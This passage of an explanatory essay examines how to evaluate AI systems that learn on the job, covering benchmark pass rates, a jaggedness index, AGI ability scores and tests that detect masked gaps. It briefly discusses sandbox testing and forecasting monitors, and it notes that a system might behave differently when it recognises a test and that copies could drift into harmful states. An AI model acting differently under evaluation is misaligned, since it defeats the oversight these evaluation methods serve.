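The falling pass rates don't show that agents fail to learn, because the average checklist grows from about 19 items at the first level to 37 at the fifth. An agent with a constant 98% chance of meeting each item, independently of the others, would pass 68% of levels with 19 items and 47% of levels with 37. A level that an agent never reaches also counts as failed, so one early mistake can make it fail five levels.

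The exam doesn't separate learning from starting skill either. Opus 5 may have come first because it learned more, or because it was the strongest model on the first day. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the value of retained knowledge would take a matching run with the harness reset before each ladder. Agents in that run would still keep their notes between levels of the same ladder, so it wouldn't measure the effect of those notes. The exam software can start an agent at any level with the earlier files supplied, so researchers could test this by comparing an agent that worked its way up to level 4 with a fresh copy that started there.

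An agent can use feedback to succeed on a retry through in-context learning alone, so a successful retry doesn't show that it will avoid the same mistake next month. Retries can also improve results at the fifth level without any retention, because the gains at each level compound. Suppose an agent that remembers nothing between levels passes each one 60% of the time with one submission and 70% with a retry. It would complete 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of five-level ladders with one submission per level and 0.7⁵, or about 17%, with retries. Better evidence of retention would be a rise in the share of later levels and ladders that an agent passes at the first attempt, compared with a copy that had no memory.

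The grader adds some uncertainty. It agreed with human graders on 96.9% of checklist items. At that rate, an average level of 27 items would have nearly one disputed item, and failing one item is enough to fail the level. *Continual Learning Exam* doesn't report how often these disagreements changed a pass into a fail.

### A number for unevenness

Neither benchmark can show whether a system is jagged, because jaggedness is a comparison with people. A score of 40% may be poor on one test and better than any person on another. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a common scale. All of them work at Google DeepMind. For each task, they take the model's score x, the average human score μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how much people's scores vary. They then calculate

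z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 1 means the model is one standard deviation above the average person. They suggest limiting z to the range from −C to C, with C at 3, for example, so that one extreme strength doesn't dominate the result. The list of z values is the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of that list:

J = √[(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²]

N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the z values. If a model is equally far above or below people on every task, J is 0.

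One example compares Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on two tasks. On the 2025 AIME, the model scored 13.2 out of 15. People averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so z, the model's distance from the human average in standard deviations, is (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the model scored 41%, while people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so z = −1.02. The two z values average 0.49 and each is about 1.5 away from that average, so J, the measure of jaggedness, is 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro is better overall and less jagged by these measures, with z values of 2.29 and 0.47 and a J of 0.91.

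Part of that improvement may come from the tests. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15 on the AIME, so it had almost no room to improve in mathematics, while its puzzle score could still rise. The comparison groups also differ, because the people who take the AIME are strong at mathematics and the ARC participants weren't selected for skill. As a result, even a model with perfect scores on both tests would have a J of about 0.47. Morris and colleagues chose the two tests only to illustrate the method and leave wider measurement to future research.

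The index also depends on which tasks are included, so adding five mathematics tests could change it even if the model stayed the same. Morris and colleagues discuss three kinds of list. Psychologists' categories of mental ability are few enough to read at a glance, but may not predict usefulness at work. Practical skills are easier for users to understand, but one European catalogue has about 14,000 of them. A list based on what people actually use AI for would be relevant to policy but would go out of date. The creators of an index have to decide whether to test the model alone or with its tools, since a calculator would raise some scores and not others.

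Morris and colleagues use the change in J to compare successive models, and the same calculation could compare one learning system with itself at several dates. But J can also fall because a system loses ability in its strongest area. Suppose an assistant has z values of 2 for spreadsheets and −1 for reading floor plans, so J is 1.5. If it then forgets most of what it knew about spreadsheets and its z value there drops to 0, J falls to 0.5. The assistant is now less jagged but also less useful, so J needs to appear alongside the profile. Some other measures don't let strengths offset weaknesses.

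Continual Learning Bench has no human averages for this calculation, but the spread of a system's scores across the six tasks still gives some indication of how uneven it is. For Sonnet 4.6, the standard deviation was about 10 points without memory and 20 when it kept its full history. The spread also rose for the other two systems in the top three, from about 15 points to 21 for GPT-5.4 with its full history and from about 7 to 21 for Sonnet in Claude Code. Keeping its full history raised Sonnet's average score on each of the six tasks, but it helped most with sales forecasting, which was already its best task. Without that task, the spread grows only from 7.6 points to 9.5. Six tasks with different scoring rules can't settle the question, but they show that a system can improve on every task and still become more uneven.

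### Testing where a system could end up

All these measurements cover only what a system has already learned. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to predict what it could become. They describe a system at any moment by a behavioural profile, a list of its capabilities and its tendencies, such as how readily it refuses dangerous requests. The profile changes as the system gains experience, and the sequence of profiles is its trajectory. Testing a system at release measures only the first profile in that sequence.

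Evaluators' first tool is a sandbox, a controlled setting where a system goes through a long series of interactions before release. Evaluators can write the interactions themselves, simulate users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose what to do next. At intervals, they pause the learning and measure the system's profile of abilities. They then repeat the process with different experiences, including hostile ones, to map which profiles the system can reach and how likely each is. They also have to allow for the possibility that the system may behave differently because it recognises a test.

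The second tool is a monitor that forecasts how a system already in use will change. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest training it on records from the sandbox, each of which pairs a system's state and later experiences with the resulting profile. The monitor would then use the current state of a customer's assistant and its likely work over the next month to estimate the chance of an undesirable profile. These estimates should be calibrated, so that the problem appears in about 10% of the cases where the monitor gives a 10% chance.

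The two ways in which copies of an assistant could drift apart are also obstacles to this plan. Small differences may grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. Suppose two copies of an assistant differ by 0.1 points on some ability, and the gap doubles every ten sessions. After 100 sessions, the gap would have grown about a thousandfold, to more than 100 points. On a 100-point scale, any forecast would be worthless long before then. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would let evaluators forecast only about 33 sessions further ahead.

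The other obstacle is that a system may have several possible end states, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call attractors. A harness that ranks notes by how often they have helped could produce them. Whichever note helps first goes to the top of the list, so the agent uses it more, which helps keep it there. One copy might end up always asking before it acts and another never asking, and watching the first for any length of time would not reveal the second's behavior. If 1% of copies end up in some harmful state, 100 independent sandbox runs have a 37% chance of missing it, and 300 runs have about a 5% chance.

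A single demonstration can prove that either obstacle exists, but proving that one doesn't is much harder. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also want developers to build systems that are easier to predict. One option is an update rule that shrinks small differences between copies with each update. Developers could also check each change before accepting it, or pause or reverse the learning when something looks wrong. Patel wants an assistant to adapt to a particular workplace, and the first option would limit how far it could.

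One argument against relying only on existing output filters is that they may detect a new ability or tendency too late or not at all, even though they can still block clearly harmful answers. Researchers in the older field of online learning could test a system fully after every update, because it had a few well-defined tasks. That isn't feasible for a general assistant that learns separately from each of its users.

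Sandboxes would also take a lot of computing power. One run of the *Continual Learning Exam* with Opus 5, including feedback and a retry, cost about $720 and took 59 hours. If each trajectory were that long, 100 of them would cost about $72,000, not counting the regular profile tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend starting with today's chatbots and agents.

Their proposal is a position paper, and it isn't yet known how common either obstacle is. The two benchmarks haven't tested the kind of learning that Patel has in mind either, because every system tested had fixed weights. Asawa and colleagues plan to add longer sequences and systems that update their weights. They also want to test whether an assistant can learn what one person wants, but Asawa doubts that current models can imitate users well enough for that. The sandboxes would have the same problem wherever they relied on simulated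 customers and managers.

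## Would learning on the job even out abilities or only hide the gaps?

An AI system that learns on the job could end up with more even abilities, less even ones, or the same gaps better hidden. In an invented example, a firm tests an office assistant on five skills when it arrives and again after a year.

| Skill | Frozen (first day) | Evened out | Widened | Masked: practised tasks, with notes | Masked: related tasks, or without notes |
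|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 90 | 90 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Emails | 80 | 85 | 95 | 85 | 80 |
| Contracts | 50 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 50 |
| Scheduling | 30 | 70 | 35 | 70 | 30 |
| Floor plans | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Mean | 54 | 76 | 66.6 | 76 | 54 |
| Range (best minus worst) | 70 | 30 | 78 | 30 | 70 |

If learning helps the weak skills most, the mean rises to 76 and the range shrinks to 30. If the assistant mainly gets feedback on work it already does well, the mean still rises to 66.6, but the range grows to 78 and the assistant gets no better at reading floor plans.

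The last two columns describe a single assistant whose gaps are masked. On tasks it has practised, and with its notes available, it does exactly as well as the assistant whose abilities evened out. On a related task it hasn't practised, or without its notes, it drops back to its first-day scores. For example, the firm may own ten buildings, and the assistant may have saved a list of the rooms in each one as people corrected its mistakes. It can then look up the size of a meeting room in any of them, but it is no better than before at reading the plan of an eleventh building.

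### What decides the outcome

A rough model shows how much the outcome depends on the feedback and on the learner. Suppose that every h corrections halve the distance between a skill's score and 100. After n corrections, a skill that started at s₀ has the score

s = 100 − (100 − s₀) × 2^(−n/h)

If every skill got exactly h corrections, the five scores would become 95, 90, 75, 65 and 60, and the range would fall from 70 to 35. Equal learning evens out abilities because the strong skills have less room to improve. The gaps can widen only if something favours the strong skills.

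Feedback can widen the gap between skills, since people tend to give a system more of the work it does well, and that work is often easier to check. Suppose every 200 corrections on a skill halve its distance from a perfect score of 100, and in a year the assistant gets 400 corrections on emails and 10 on floor plans. Its email score rises from 80 to 95 and its floor plan score from 20 to 23, so the gap grows from 60 points to 72.

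A learner with better sample efficiency would end up with a smaller gap from the same feedback. If h were 10, the email score would reach almost 100, and ten corrections would raise the floor plan score to 60. The gap would shrink to about 40 points, although the assistant got 40 times as much feedback on emails.

Transfer can also help a skill that gets little practice. With h at 200, ten corrections on contracts would raise that score only from 50 to 52. If each of the 400 corrections on emails also counted as half a correction on contracts, the score would reach 76. Emails and contracts are similar enough for some transfer, but practice with emails would probably do very little for floor plans.

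The formula assumes that enough experience could take any skill to 100. That is reasonable for scheduling, where the assistant mostly lacks information, such as who can't meet on Mondays. It may be wrong for floor plans if the failure comes from how the model processes images. Masking is most likely for gaps like this, when the same questions keep coming up and the assistant can save the answers. An answer from a saved list of rooms gets the same approval as one from reading the plan correctly, so the feedback doesn't push the assistant to learn to read plans.

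The result also depends on the scale. On a scale that stops at 100, the range in this example can grow by at most 10 points, and it can't grow at all once the lowest score is above 30. METR's time horizons have no upper limit, and the gap in hours between two of them grows even if both increase by the same factor. So two firms using the same assistant could report opposite findings about whether its abilities were evening out.

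### GPT-5's zero for memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to score a real system on separate abilities. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistics on human ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 points.

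| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is the ability closest to learning on the job. The sample questions ask for the name of a person the system met yesterday, the main conflict in a film it watched last weekend, or a balance sheet in the format people agreed on earlier in the week. Both models scored zero on every part of this ability. Hendrycks and colleagues think the lack of long-term memory may be the most significant bottleneck, because a system with "amnesia" has to relearn the context in every interaction.

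The table also shows how much of the unevenness comes from the missing memory. With each ability as a percentage, the standard deviation of the ten scores rose from about 27 points for GPT-4 to 31 for GPT-5. Without the storage row, it barely changed, going from about 27 to 26. So the newer model was more uneven only because its other abilities improved while storage stayed at zero.

But if GPT-5 had full marks for storage and nothing else changed, the standard deviation would fall only to about 27. Vision, working memory and speed would still be far behind mathematics. To even out the profile much further, a system would have to use its new memory to improve those abilities. Experience might improve its vision but probably wouldn't make it react faster.

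These scores are approximate. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but leave the grading to people, who may disagree, and they chose equal weights to reward breadth. The scores are also old. In August 2026, the framework's website still gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its AI scores from the 2025 table. Benjamin Todd, who didn't run the tests, guesses in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5.4 with an agent's harness would do better, especially on memory, but he highly doubts that it would reach 100% on every ability.

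### Scoring a system by its weakest ability

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can be misleading. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for memory storage would score 90%, but its amnesia would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, arguing that a slow system can still learn, whereas one that retains nothing can't build on experience. He proposes weights based mainly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. His sample weights, which he describes as only a starting point, don't solve the problem he raises, because they give storage (7%) and speed (6%) nearly the same weight. Under these weights, GPT-5's total rises from 57% to about 64%.

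Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes how the scores are combined. His formula is

C(p) = [(1/n) × Σ max(sᵢ, ε)^p]^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score on ability i as a fraction of the human level, and n is the number of abilities. The exponent p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. The floor ε, one millionth, keeps a single zero score from making the whole result zero.

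For GPT-5, the geometric mean of the scores in the table is

(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.000001 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) ≈ 0.15

That is 15%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. Fourati gets 16% because he starts from a total of 58%. His final measure averages C(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

He also simulates a model identical to GPT-5 except for a storage score of 30%. The ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean would rise from 15% to 54%. This reflects the idea that fixing the worst weakness matters most, but much of the increase comes from the choice of floor. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for storage instead of zero, its geometric mean would have been 39%. The geometric mean is therefore a good warning sign but a poor way to track progress, since a one-point gain in storage would more than double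 it.

Fourati finds some support in GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, about 10% and 18% in two versions, which were closer to 24% than to 58%. The match ended when Claude Opus 5, with fixed weights, scored 90.4% on those puzzles, because a system with no long-term storage can't score more than about 38% on Fourati's measure, however good its other nine abilities are.

His measure also doesn't separate the invented assistants very well. The first-day assistant has a geometric mean of 46. This rises to 75 if its abilities even out, but it also rises to 56 if the gaps widen, because the gains in emails and contracts outweigh the lack of progress on floor plans. The masked assistant also scores 75. No way of combining scores can reveal masking, because the workaround raises the scores being combined.

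### When a strength stands in for a weakness

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and describe two common ones. In one, people make up for missing long-term storage by putting everything the system needs, such as a whole codebase, into a very long context. They say this is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and doesn't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

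The other is search, which lets a model look up facts it might otherwise invent. This hides how unreliably it recalls what it learned in training. Hendrycks and colleagues think search also hides a more serious weakness, the lack of a memory of its own that grows with private conversations and changing circumstances. They suggest real long-term memory might be a module, such as a LoRA add-on, that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

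An employer could reasonably answer that a workaround that works every time is, in practice, an ability. People keep diaries and use calculators, and we still consider an accountant who uses a spreadsheet able to add up. A commenter on Todd's essay points out that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable again with mathematical software. Any comparison with human ability therefore depends on which tools people may use.

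*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition of AGI proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't state whether a system's performance with the help of prompts is enough. Other definitions are more generous. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a commentary by a research firm, counts GPT-6 Astra as an early form of AGI partly because it learned during the ARC-AGI-3 games, with a harness that improved its memory. But the commentary also says that "the learning dies with the run", so this kind of learning wouldn't earn a system any points on questions about last weekend's film.

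Todd thinks some of the gaps are in the models' raw skills, so he rejects the related view that models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and only need the right scaffolding, meaning the software and tools around them. Even if he is wrong about that, he says, building the scaffolding is a big part of the challenge, and nobody has finished it.

How far the employer's answer holds depends mostly on how often the work changes. The masked assistant gets 60% of questions right about the ten buildings on its list and 20% about any other building. If q is the share of questions about other buildings, its overall score is

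60 − 40q

If one question in 20 is about another building, the assistant scores 58, and the firm will hardly notice the gap. If half the questions are, it scores 40. A property manager with a fixed set of buildings can treat the list as an ability, but an estate agent who gets new plans every day can't.

Even a good workaround may fail too often in a long job, because small errors accumulate. An assistant that finds the right note 95% of the time would find all 20 notes for a job only 36% of the time. The notes can also become outdated. If the firm knocks down a wall, the list will be wrong until somebody corrects it.

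The employer's answer is weakest when someone uses the score to predict other work. A person who can answer questions about ten buildings from their plans can almost certainly read an eleventh plan, and could probably read a seating chart too. People are used to drawing such conclusions from test results, but for the masked assistant they would be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that people who mistake contortions for real breadth may misjudge when AGI will arrive.

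### Telling the three outcomes apart

The firm can test each skill separately and compare the results with those of a frozen copy tested on the same day to see whether the gaps have narrowed or widened. To detect masking, it also has to change the task and remove the notes. As another example with invented scores, suppose the firm tests four assistants on floor plans after a year of corrections.

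| What the assistant did with the corrections | Old buildings, with notes | New building, with notes | New building, without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Saved a list of rooms | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrote down a method for reading plans | 60 | 55 | 20 |
| Learned to read plans by changing its weights | 60 | 55 | 55 |

The assistant with the list still can't read plans, while the one with the written method can, but only with its notes, which make up for its lack of long-term memory. Most employers could accept that as long as the notes stay available. Any system with fixed weights will return to its first-day score if a tester removes everything it has saved, so testing such a system on a new building is more informative.

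Reynolds proposes a similar test with three conditions. The tester runs the system with all its supports, then with damaged ones, such as a document store with 30% of its entries missing or corrupted, and then with none. In his example, two imaginary systems both score 80% on retrieval at first. One drops to 45% with a limited context and 20% with none, so the context was making up for a missing ability. The other drops only to 70% with a damaged store and 65% without it, which suggests the store was adding to an ability the system already had.

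He would also calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores to measure whether the assistant's profile keeps its shape without the supports. For the masked assistant, this would be falsely reassuring. Its five scores with notes and its five without them have a correlation of 0.98, because its best skill is still the best and its worst is still the worst, even though its floor plan score has fallen from 60 to 20. Reynolds recognises this problem and wants testers to report the change in the average score too, but a drop from 76 to 54 still doesn't identify the skills that collapsed, so the firm needs to look at the drop in each one.

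To test lasting memory, Reynolds would teach a system something, check it immediately, and test it again after 24 hours, 72 hours and seven days, each time in a fresh session with no tools or earlier context. The result is the average of

later score / score just after teaching

with each ratio limited to 1. This gives credit for what the system knew before the lesson. Applied to the four skills on which the masked assistant seemed to improve, the formula would give an average of 0.59 without notes, although the assistant had kept nothing. Subtracting the first-day score from both numbers corrects this:

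share kept = (later score − first-day score) / (score just after teaching − first-day score)

The masked assistant now gets 0 on every skill. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) suggests teaching new facts over several days and testing recall the next day and a week later to plot a forgetting curve. This is closer to how people learn at work.

All of these tests can be small if the gap is wide. On 20 plans of new buildings, an assistant that reads 60% of them correctly would get about 12 right, and one that reads 20% correctly would get about 4. With a pass mark of 8, the firm would misjudge either assistant only about 2 or 3% of the time. Confirming small gains takes far more examples, as with the payment reminders.

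The firm also shouldn't let the assistant or its developer see the test in advance, or the new building may end up on the list. Reynolds proposes announcing the kinds of changes the tests will include, drawing the actual changes at random, and publishing the random seeds only after testing ends.
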